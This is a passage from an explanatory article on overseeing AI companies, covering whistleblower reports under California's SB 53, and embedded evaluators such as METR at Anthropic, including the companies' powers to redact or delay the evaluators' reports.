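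An accurate tip can also fail to earn an award. The SEC pays only if a tip leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions, so it pays nothing for an accurate report of a small fraud, a matter for another agency, or something it never had the staff to pursue. Estimating how often tips are wrong would require thoroughly investigating a random sample of them, much as doctors reviewed patients' records to count unreported harm.

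The same problem will arise with AI. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised yearly figures on reports from covered employees. A year with 40 reports and no prosecutions could mean that the staff were mistaken, that the dangers broke no rule, or that the companies fixed the problems.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators avoid some of the difficulties employees face. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access, and compared them to examiners inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later OpenAI brought in four organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

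The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. A bank examiner works for the government and can demand documents by law, while METR is inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. METR can publish its conclusions, though, whereas examiners' reports on individual banks are normally secret.

The power to redact matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, for example, rested on a difficult judgement about how fast AI is speeding up research, and without the evidence readers would have to take the conclusion on trust. Redaction matters less when METR finds that a company skipped a promised test, because readers will understand the problem even if the company blacks out the test's name. A delay can do similar harm to removing evidence, since a warning about a model's release is much less useful two weeks after the release.

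Evaluators have two advantages over staff. Looking for problems is their job, so they don't have to find time for it or explain to a manager why they are asking. Their careers also depend less on the company, although an organisation that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. METR declined to comment when NPR asked about the dismissals at OpenAI.

Six evaluators can't watch a company with thousands of employees and far more agents. They have to choose where to look, and the best guide is often an engineer who noticed something odd, even if the engineer isn't sure that anything is wrong. The evaluators can then examine the records, judge how serious the problem is and publish a conclusion that outsiders will believe more readily than an anonymous leak.

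This only works if such a conversation is safe for the employee. SB 53 doesn't list evaluators among the people staff can report to, so for now an employee's protection depends largely on what the company has agreed to. A company could promise in writing that staff may answer any evaluator's question about safety and raise concerns the evaluator hasn't asked about. California could also add embedded evaluators to the list in SB 53, which would give someone in Korbak's position a legal right to rely on when the company decides he has said too much.
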